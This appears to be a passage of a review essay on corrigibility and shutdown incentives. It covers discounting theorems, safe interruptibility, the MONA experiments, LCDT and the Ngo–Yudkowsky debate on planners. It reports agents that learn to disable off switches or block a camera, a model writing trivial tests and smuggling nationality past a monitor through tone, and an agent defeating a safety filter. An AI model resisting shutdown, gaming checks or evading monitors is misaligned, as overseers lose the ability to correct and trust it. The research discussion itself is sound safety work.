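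A small example shows why the discount factor matters to this kind of result. An agent can enter a shutdown state at once and remain there, or walk five steps further, earning nothing on the way, to one of three other places and remain there. Each of the four places gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent is given all four values before it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the five-step delay reduces the value of the other places by only about 5%, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in about 71% of cases. With a discount factor of 0.5, the delay reduces their value by about 97%, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in only about 2% of cases. The best alternative is equally likely to give a higher reward per step than shutdown in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how heavily the agent discounts delayed rewards.

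Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built on Turner's work in 2023 to ask what a trained agent would do in a situation it has never met. Their theorem, as Thorstad describes it, concerns an agent that can either shut down or move on to states that include a recurrent state, meaning one to which it can always return. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state produces a function under which shutdown is no longer optimal, provided the discount factor is high enough. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, and more recurrent states mean more counterparts. If training leaves all these functions equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The theorem gives no such result for a low discount factor, because a reward that the agent can collect only occasionally or after a delay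 may then be worth too little to outweigh the reward for shutting down.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of both theorems but disagrees about what follows from them. He disputes the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that lets people shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

Krakovna and Kramar place no constraint on the rewards an agent learns for states it didn't visit in training. Thorstad argues that training does constrain these rewards. He compares this to a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person has never been in this situation but knows not to steal other people's animals, however many other things they could do with the snake. Thorstad says trained networks also generalise from familiar cases to similar new ones, although not perfectly. This is a strong objection to treating all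 reward functions as equally likely, but a weaker reason to expect good behaviour around off switches, because an agent can only generalise from what its training contained. He welcomes proposals to include more shutdown requests in training.

He argues against Thornley by adding a step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it acts. An agent that cares about human preferences may then no longer be indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, because interfering now means disobeying a request. Even if it remains indifferent, the request is evidence that people may know of a danger it has missed, so it should raise its estimate of the chance of a disaster. An agent that wants to avoid disasters may then prefer to shut down, even though all six of Thornley's conditions still hold. Researchers have used the same idea in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning,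 a design in which the agent treats people's behaviour as evidence about what they want.

Thornley doubts that developers could train a reliable aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. An agent that learns not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one, and its aversion might fail when the stakes are higher than any in training. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that Thornley hasn't shown that the agent would have this disposition.

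A short horizon removes a reason to resist shutdown, but it also removes a reason to comply. Suppose a shutdown request comes with a warning that if the agent keeps running, there is a 2% chance of a disaster fifty steps from now, which the agent values at −10,000 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is about 121 points after discounting. The agent's future rewards are worth at most 99 points, so it has a reason to shut down voluntarily. With a discount factor of 0.7, the expected loss is a few millionths of a point, and the agent will keep running unless somebody stops it. It won't give up 2 points to disable the switch, but the warning has no effect on it. Thorstad's remedy is for patient agents with good values, so a developer who relies on impatience needs a working switch.

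### Learning to avoid interruption without looking ahead

So far the agent has compared future outcomes, or behaved as if it did. But the cover-brushing robot learned to avoid shutdown by trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that whether training teaches an agent to avoid shutdown depends on a detail of the learning rule.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it this, but the interruptions changed the task it learns from.

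Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses a button to interrupt the robot, a separate policy (such as "stand still") temporarily takes over. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions.

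Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning stored values. After every step, each method moves the stored value of the last action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation. They measure the value of the new situation differently:

- Q-learning uses the highest stored value among the actions available there.
- Sarsa uses the stored value of the action that the agent actually takes there.

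In the coffee robot example, walking past the switch leads into the corridor, where somebody makes the robot stand still half the time. Without discounting, carrying on from the corridor is worth 10 points, standing still is worth 0, and locking the cover first is worth 9. Q-learning values the corridor by its best action, which is to carry on, so it gives walking past a value of 10. The forced stops lower only the value of standing still. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the stops, so it gives walking past a value of 5. Because locking the cover is worth 9, the Q-learning robot walks past the switch and the Sarsa robot locks the cover.

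In terms of the break-even formula, Q-learning behaves as though p were 0, so it never has an incentive to disable the switch, however close g is to 1. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) classifies this as safety through ignorance, because the agent acts as if it will always be free to choose the best action later. Sarsa in effect estimates p from experience, without modelling the switch or looking ahead.

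The result for Q-learning depends on several assumptions. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time at first. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a press takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. The agent must also be able to reach any situation from any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. And if developers record a stop as the end of the run, with no further reward, then no action is forced and Q-learning counts the lost reward like any other bad result.

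Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. They show that Sarsa ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does, if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. This version of Sarsa is still on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the best policy. The result rules out earlier researchers' suspicion that Sarsa responds to interruptions because it is on-policy.

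Evolution strategies create the strongest incentive to avoid interruption. These methods try out many variants of a policy, score the total reward of each, and shift towards the variants that did well. Because only the score matters, they favour any behaviour that keeps interruptions from lowering it, such as disabling an off switch in advance. If an overseer lets only understandable policies act, training might also favour a policy that merely looks understandable. The horizon here is the length of the run that the developers score. If they score whole days, training can favour a policy whose actions in the morning prevent a shutdown in the evening, even if the policy only reacts to its current inputs. Langlois and Everitt mention a similar case, an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter meant to block its dangerous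 actions.

Not every agent should ignore changes to its actions. An agent that does so also fails to learn to avoid damaging its own motors, because a broken motor changes its actions much as an operator does.

A long horizon doesn't have to make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. Safe interruptibility is only part of corrigibility, however. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, distinguishes a safe change of policy, which he calls interruptibility, from a safe change of values.

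### When acceptance of shutdown carries over

Developers test a system in one setting and use it in another. A horizon short enough to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown in the laboratory may be too long in an office where the system can reach the off switch more easily. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when a policy that accepts shutdown in one setting also accepts it in a slightly different one. The paper represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

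Their first result is about agents that score close to the optimum for a known reward function. Suppose that in the original setting, every policy within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum that doesn't "play dead" reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. Two settings are similar if their situations offer nearly the same rewards and lead to similar situations with nearly the same probabilities.

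Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An example is a standby mode that is just like "off", except that the robot has a tiny chance of turning back on. This is an arbitrarily small change by the measure of similarity, but it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. The theorem assumes there are no such states, so developers using it have to check for them separately.

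The break-even example illustrates the margin ε. With a 50% chance of shutdown and a penalty of 2 points for disabling the switch, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would lose a net 1.5 points by disabling it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.79 would lose only about 0.12. Both leave the switch alone, so they would look equally safe in a test that recorded only behaviour. But if the penalty were slightly smaller, only the second agent would disable the switch.

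The other result applies even to policies that are far from optimal or don't pursue a reward. Gunter and colleagues treat a language model as a fixed function from an input, represented as a list of numbers, to probabilities for the next piece of text. If small changes in the input can cause only limited changes in the output, then a slightly different setting can raise the probability of not shutting down by only a limited amount. This result is more relevant to systems that don't plan, since it would hold even for a system that consists only of reflexes, as long as similar inputs get similar responses.

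Neither result shows that a system is safe to begin with. Gunter and colleagues start from an agent that already accepts shutdown, perhaps because it discounts the future heavily or because shutdown gives it a reward of 0 and everything else gives it a negative reward. Their definition also permits an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later. The result for near-optimal agents requires the developers to know which reward function the agent pursues, so it gives no protection if training has instilled a different one. Both results apply only to small changes in the setting, so they don't cover a drop in the penalty for disabling the switch from 2 points to 0.1.

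## Training agents to optimise one step at a time

An agent that ignores everything after its next step has no reason to protect its own future, but it also seems unable to do much useful work. One way round this is to keep the agent short-sighted but reward each action according to how much it is expected to help with the whole task, as judged by a person or a model standing in for one. The agent optimises the reward for its next action and ignores later rewards. For example, a robot can cross a building to fetch coffee if somebody rates each turn by whether it leads towards the kitchen.

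### Approval in place of outcomes

Christiano proposed agents of this type in the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate most highly, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses the one it expects to lead to the best outcome. Christiano expected approval-direction to keep the benefits of pursuing a goal in most situations, while being easier to define and less sensitive to errors. It also makes the overseer's job more manageable, because the overseer only has to judge how good each action seems. Scoring outcomes for a very capable agent would in principle require evaluating the entire future.

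The act-based agent described in the introduction serves its overseer's short-term preferences. Approval direction is a concrete version in which the overseer's ratings stand for those preferences. Christiano argues that such an agent should stay correctable even if it predicts the ratings imperfectly. His reason is that if the agent is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, the agent has the information it needs to predict that the overseer would object. Yudkowsky suggested that this prediction seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that it is objectively easier to tell whether a proposed action misleads somebody than to invent a strategic deception, and that agents should get better at such predictions as they become smarter.

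He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves the long-term values it shares with its overseer. If their values differ even slightly, the two become adversaries and the agent no longer has a reason to accept correction. An approval-directed agent with a similar error in its model of its overseer would still have its reason to accept correction.

Christiano relies on adversarial training to handle conditions unlike those in training. Developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them. His argument is about what approval-directed agents would do, and building one is a separate problem. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) restates the case for such agents but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of algorithms Christiano hoped to use to build them, as unlikely to work well.

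### The reward for a single step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google DeepMind, turns the idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is designed to prevent reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would not want if they understood it. It targets multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps together produce the reward and no single step would be enough. Such hacks can be hard to detect, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

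Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, adjusts the action at step i according to the sum

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

where r(i) is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces this sum with

r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, developers can keep their usual training algorithm. They record complete runs, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a whole run.

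In the coffee example, neither walking past the off switch nor locking its cover earns points immediately. Ordinary training credits these actions with the points for later deliveries, so the robot learns that locking is worth 9 points and walking past is worth 5. Under MONA, later deliveries have no effect on this step. An overseer who gives 5 points for moving towards the kitchen and none for closing a cover will train the robot to walk past, even without knowing that the cover has anything to do with shutdown.

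Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of what influences what during training. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, reward and approval. Because approval is included, the agent still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the person rating it. MONA therefore does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

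### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first.

In one task, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. A second copy of the model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

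After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Because each character lost it 0.002 points, this code scored 0.016 points more than a call to Python's sorting function would have. The MONA model's code sorted the list. That model earned a lower reward in training but did better on independent tests that the researchers had held back.

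In the other language task, the model assessed loan applications. It first summarised an application, with a monitor penalising any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

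MONA reached a score of roughly 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, its summary praised a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English applicant with the same figures, it warned that very little income was left over. When the researchers switched the nationalities and nothing else, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. The monitor seems to have mattered little, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still conveyed nationality through tone.

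The third experiment used no language model, and it comes closest to the problem of shutdown. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each of two boxes that it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going into the hole. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with one box, in effect disabling the device that would stop it, and then collect points for both.

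Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, and one-step MONA agents did not. When the researchers added large random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera. Agents trained with no approval at all also needed a longer horizon to complete the task. The researchers also started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed this behaviour. So the method changes what training rewards as well as what the agent happens to try.

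These results are encouraging, but the approval in the camera experiment was unusually good. The researchers calculated it from a policy that was optimal for the reward they intended, so before they added errors, the overseer already knew the right answer. A further experiment, on auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce a multi-step hack for MONA to prevent. The two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices, and they sometimes tried this while exploring, but both ended up bidding to their limits.

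MONA reduced the agent's reward in the loan task by as much as 0.6 points per application, but all of that reward depended on discrimination that the designers did not want. In other tasks, the lost reward could be valuable. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would rarely if ever find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring, and presented it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

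### When the overseer's foresight comes back through the reward

The main criticism of the method is that it only moves the planning from the agent to the overseer. If the overseer rates actions highly when they serve good long-term plans, an agent that maximises its ratings will carry out those plans, including any part that involves staying switched on.

A theorem in *MONA* makes this precise, although Farquhar and colleagues present it as good news. If the approval for each action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would then collect, the one-step agent learns a policy that is optimal for the whole task. A myopic agent can therefore in principle do anything that a far-sighted one can. But if the reward has a flaw, the optimal policy exploits it. An overseer who accurately estimates how many points the coffee robot will earn gives 9 points to locking the cover and 5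 to walking past, so the robot locks the cover even though it optimises only one step.

The researchers produced a failure of this kind in the loan task. Instead of using approval, they scored each summary by the result when a frozen copy of the model used it to make the loan decision. The model in training could no longer cooperate with its future self, but the hack came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

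The criticism is therefore correct about overseers who rate actions by the results they observe or accurately predict. It has less force against overseers who rate an action by whether they can see why it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce the approval in roughly decreasing order of safety:

- The overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
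- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent finishes the task.
- The overseer hands the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market.
- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and rates the action by the result.
- The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
- The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

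They expect the second option will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments. The prediction market shows how easily the later options on the list can go wrong. Traders might notice that a loan summary conveys nationality, predict that it will score highly and bid up its price. The overseer would then reward the summary without learning why the traders liked it.

This approach relies mostly on the overseer, who must be able to evaluate a single step accurately. Developers have to make each step small enough to evaluate and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

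The overseer must also give no extra credit for actions they don't understand. This is easier than detecting a hack, which is the method's main advantage. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money, and a scanner checks the code it sends out. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who has never thought of this trick will still see no benefit in compressing the code, so MONA gives the agent no reason to do it. The protection fails if the agent can convince the overseer that the action is useful. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely. If the coffee robot can persuade its overseer that covers should be shut to keep out dust, it will get approval for shutting them.

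The one-step agent of the previous section drove over its switch's cable to save a hundredth of a point. Unlike a short horizon, a competent overseer's approval can make that choice score worse, and it can also reward the agent for reporting a broken switch, which is a form of active assistance. Both require the overseer to recognise the cable and care about it. None of the *MONA* experiments tests this.

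### A short training horizon does not guarantee a short-sighted system

MONA limits which rewards can change the agent during training, but it does not directly limit what the trained agent considers when it acts. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs, and researchers have found signs of planning inside networks not designed to plan.

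Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that the agent has no such hacks. A model that developers gave a lasting character in earlier training may pursue aims that the one-step reward never encouraged. They cite Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a network trained myopically might still learn to do its own optimisation while it runs. An agent can also stumble into a hack when the preparatory step happens to earn an immediate reward. A slightly longer horizon doesn't always produce a better plan, either. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

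*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown that a myopic learning rule can produce far-sighted behaviour if it runs inside another process. The study examined learners that can change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to use the second method hidden if the learning algorithm prevents the recommender from finding that method.

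Their simplest test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but loses it a whole point on the next move. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect, although an agent that always cooperates scores more in the long run. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it shows that the agent is giving up points now to improve its own future. Simple learners with a discount factor of 0 passed the test by defecting.

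Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the learning rule inside each one still pushed it to defect. The outer loop copied the cooperators because, when it compared scores, a learner that had been cooperating earned 0 on its latest move and one that had been defecting earned −0.5.

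Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better without the agent having to consider the future.

As a remedy, the researchers switched each learner to a different copy of the game after every move, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, though it still reached about 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests more. Because the simulation's design guaranteed some change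 in readers, it shows only that the outer loop can increase that change.

These learners were tiny, and one had a single adjustable number, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size. A company could train ten agents with MONA, run each for a month and keep the one with the best results. Like the evolution strategies in the previous section, this selection would favour whatever improves a month's results, which might include avoiding shutdown.

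### An agent that assumes it cannot influence anyone

If training can't guarantee a short-sighted system, developers might specify how the system should reason and then check whether it does. Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski worked on this problem under the name "myopia". Demski studied "partial agency", in which a system optimises some things but not others that it could also affect. For instance, a predictor may adjust its predictions to fit the world without changing the world to make them accurate. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, uses the term "time-limited myopic" for agents that give later rewards no weight. If its task is to imitate a person, such an agent will never imitate badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier.

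*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) looks for a stronger definition, partly because Krueger and colleagues had shown that a discount factor of 0 isn't enough. It starts from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. The agent has a causal model, a diagram of arrows showing what influences what. Before it chooses, an LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") deletes the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It replaces the deleted influence with a fixed guess about how those decisions will turn out.

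The agent therefore acts as if nothing it does can change what anyone decides, which removes the usual reason for deception. In one test in the post, an agent may be in training, where an overseer is watching, or in use, where nobody is. Misbehaving in training brings a small reward and ends the run, while misbehaving in use brings four times as much. A far-sighted agent has a reason to behave well until it is in use. An LCDT agent assumes it can't affect the overseer, so it is indifferent in training and prefers to misbehave in use. Since it can't tell which situation it is in, it misbehaves in both, and its developers find out during training.

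An LCDT agent could not seek a person's approval in the way Christiano proposed, which is a serious limitation. If a human rates the agent's actions, the agent assumes that its choice of action can't affect the rating, so every action seems equally good to it. For the same reason, it sees no point in asking somebody to open a door. The post suggests using such agents as simulators instead, for example to work out what a hypothetical group of people would answer after consulting one another.

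Readers of the post raised another problem with the deleted arrows. If the agent can burn a kite that somebody is flying, it has to assume that doing so won't change what the person does next, so it may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger was willing to accept such a model, because the agent uses it only to choose actions and can keep an accurate one for learning. But one of them also pointed out that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will make the same decisions regardless.

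LCDT also works only if the model marks every agent as an agent. If the model represents a person as a large collection of cells, with no part labelled as a decision-maker, the agent deletes no arrows and is free to deceive that person. And the theory permits long plans that don't pass through anyone's decisions. An LCDT agent might start building a factory today if its fixed guess is that its future self will probably continue the work. A fixed guess that its future self will do nothing would rule out the factory, but it would also leave the agent no reason to begin a long calculation.

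Whether the agent has a reason to disable its off switch depends on how the switch is wired. Suppose the coffee robot's switch cuts the power to its wheels, and the robot can disconnect the switch. The robot assumes that it can't change whether somebody presses the switch. But pressing it stops the wheels without any further decision, so the robot can still work out that disconnecting it will keep the wheels turning. If the robot expects its future self to go on driving towards the office, it has a reason to disconnect the switch. But it has no reason to hide what it has done, because it assumes that nobody will act differently after finding out.

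## Systems that predict or propose plans but do not act

The coffee robot can disconnect its off switch because it can move and handle objects. Some designers would remove these abilities and keep only a program that answers questions, makes forecasts or writes plans. The program then affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. It may still plan extremely well, but it can prevent its own shutdown only by influencing a reader, and some designs also try to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so.

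### Tool AI

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He argued that a tool and an agent can do the same calculation to find the action that scores highest on some measure, but only the agent then takes that action. Most software already works like the tool, and Karnofsky thought very advanced AI could too.

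A tool of this kind still plans (P1), and its model could include its own shutdown (P2). Removing its ability to act mainly weakens P4. A mapping program also cannot act, but it is harmless largely because its model covers only roads, it scores routes by something simple like travel time, and a driver can usually spot a bad route. These conditions may not hold for a tool that plans a company's next ten years.

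Suppose the office moves the coffee robot's planning to a desktop program that prints instructions for the robot. The program prints "lock the cover of the off switch, then fetch the coffee", because that plan is worth 9 points and the plan without locking is worth 5. A manager who reads the printout can cross out the first step, though she might miss it if the printout had 4,000 steps. Following the plan would make the robot resist correction, but the program itself does nothing to stop the manager from closing its window.

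### Ngo's planner and Yudkowsky's reply

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated such systems in 2021. Ngo started from the idea that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. It might understand the world better than people do and still be much less of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI system affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task.

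He made a partial exception for mathematics. If a machine-checkable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would try to build a system that found the proof by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. Science worried him more, because it involves hypotheses about the real world and usually experiments. To design an experiment, a system has to search for a set-up that will have particular results. He thought a system that only analysed data it had not helped collect might be less dangerous than one doing active science, though more dangerous than one doing mathematics.

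When Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans, Yudkowsky also asked what would make it safer. If a system designs DNA sequences for building tiny machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends them straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without selecting them for their results, and asked why a planning system couldn't treat plans in the same way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path to an outcome, so a process that reliably produces good plans is selecting for outcomes. He illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. If one of its outputs kills the programmers, that is because, as a fact about the world, killing them leads to more paperclips.

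Ngo next proposed a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, but he had reservations. Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system concerned only with hypothetical problems. An output that would harm its readers in the imagined situation might also harm its actual readers. Anyone could also describe the actual world to the system and call it hypothetical. Nate Soares, who moderated the exchange, noted that the system would still only be describing plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said that one line of outer shell command would make the planner dangerous.

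Ngo also asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, perhaps by limiting its output to a short, general description. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also did not think a plan was safe just because it was short, because the danger came from how much the system had to search to find it. He said a plan that took no search to find would be about as useful as a program that prints "go save the world".

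### What the paperclip machine establishes

Yudkowsky's reply supports the conclusion that people may follow a harmful plan if three things are true:

- A plan that reliably achieves something difficult comes from a process that selects for that result.
- Some of the plans that score highest include steps people would reject if they understood them.
- People will carry out such a plan without noticing those steps.

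The claim about selection is close to true by definition for unsolved problems, but weaker for familiar ones. A system that recites a standard surgical procedure gives its reader a plan that works, but surgeons selected that plan by trying alternatives. Systems that mostly recombine what people already know are therefore poor examples of what Yudkowsky had in mind, and he called GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, a complicated case for this reason.

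The score determines whether the best-scoring plans include objectionable steps. If the desktop program subtracted more than 4 points for locking the cover, it would print the plan that leaves the switch alone. But Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here, because designers can only penalise the steps they think of. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the later discussion, agreed that this kind of search was a major danger. But he saw a substantial chance that systems would use it to pursue goals good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, even without much work on alignment.

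Separating planning from acting helps most with the third claim. Shah argued that a plan on paper can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. A system that only states its plans would therefore need more intelligence to be as dangerous as one that acts. Yudkowsky replied that a plan too weak to have inhumanly large consequences is useless, and that people could not check a plan strong enough to save the world. They disagree about how much valuable work could be done with plans between these extremes.

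Even if all three claims are true, they don't show that the planner will resist correction. It would do so only if it selected its outputs for their effect on its own shutdown. The paperclip machine does this because it selects outputs by all their actual effects, including those on itself. A hypothetical planner instead selects plans by what would happen if somebody followed them.

Suppose a planner can print one of two plans. The blunt plan is worth 10 points if people follow it, but they have only a 30% chance of doing so. The tactful plan is worth 8 points if people follow it, and they have a 90% chance of doing so. A planner that scores each plan as if people will follow it prints the blunt one. A planner that scores each plan by the expected results of printing it prints the tactful one, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and 0.3 × 10 = 3. The second planner is an agent whose only action is to print.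 Unlike the first, it has an incentive to be persuasive and, if it also counts the points from tomorrow's plans, an incentive to stay switched on.

Which of these planners developers get depends on how they train it. If they reward plans for what happens after people read them, they are training a planner that chooses what to print by its effects on the world, even if it can only print. If they reward plans for the reader's approval, they are training it to please the reader. Yudkowsky's doubt that training would produce a purely hypothetical planner therefore raises a more serious problem for corrigibility than his paperclip machine does.

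Soares also argued that a plan that works in many circumstances must have ways of getting back on course when something disturbs it. People's attempts to stop or redirect the plan are also disturbances, so developers are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except those attempts. This is a good reason to expect an effective plan to be hard to stop once it is under way, like the plan that locks the cover. The argument extends to the planner only if the plan depends on the planner. If the office has to consult the desktop program every morning, closing the program disrupts the plan, and the printout might include an instruction to keep it running, though the staff could still refuse.

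One line of command can turn a planner into a system that acts on its plans, and users now routinely run language models in loops that carry out their suggestions. The protection is therefore easy to remove, which matters a great deal if companies have commercial reasons to remove it. But adding the command creates a different system, so this does not show that the planner resists shutdown without it.

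### When the answer is an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes how the command could come from the system itself. Veedrac imagines a very capable language model that has no goals and only answers questions. A user asks it how to get a great many paperclips. One very effective answer is a short program that repeatedly queries the model for the next step and carries it out. Running the program creates an agent that pursues paperclips, although the model itself still has no goals. The title means that the danger comes from strong optimisation, which does harm through agents.

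The essay argues that a program can pursue a goal for weeks even if the model it calls has no desires and keeps nothing in memory between questions, two properties that make some people feel safe. But the story requires a model that selects its answers by how many paperclips they would actually produce, and a user who runs the code. A model that imitates ordinary advice would recommend an office supplier.

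In this story too, something other than the original system resists shutdown. The model does nothing to stop its developers from switching it off. But the program depends on the model and would stop if the model were switched off, so it might copy the model to another computer. The developers could then still switch off the model on their own machines, but they would not control the copy.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

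A system that proposes no plans can still influence the world through its predictions. Suppose a forecasting program publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is low, savers leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 10%. If the forecast is high, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate once published.

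Developers often score a forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. A lower score is better. The forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and the forecast of 99% has one of about 0.01. A program that learns from the scores of its published forecasts can therefore improve its score by causing a bank run, much as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could do better by making its readers more predictable.

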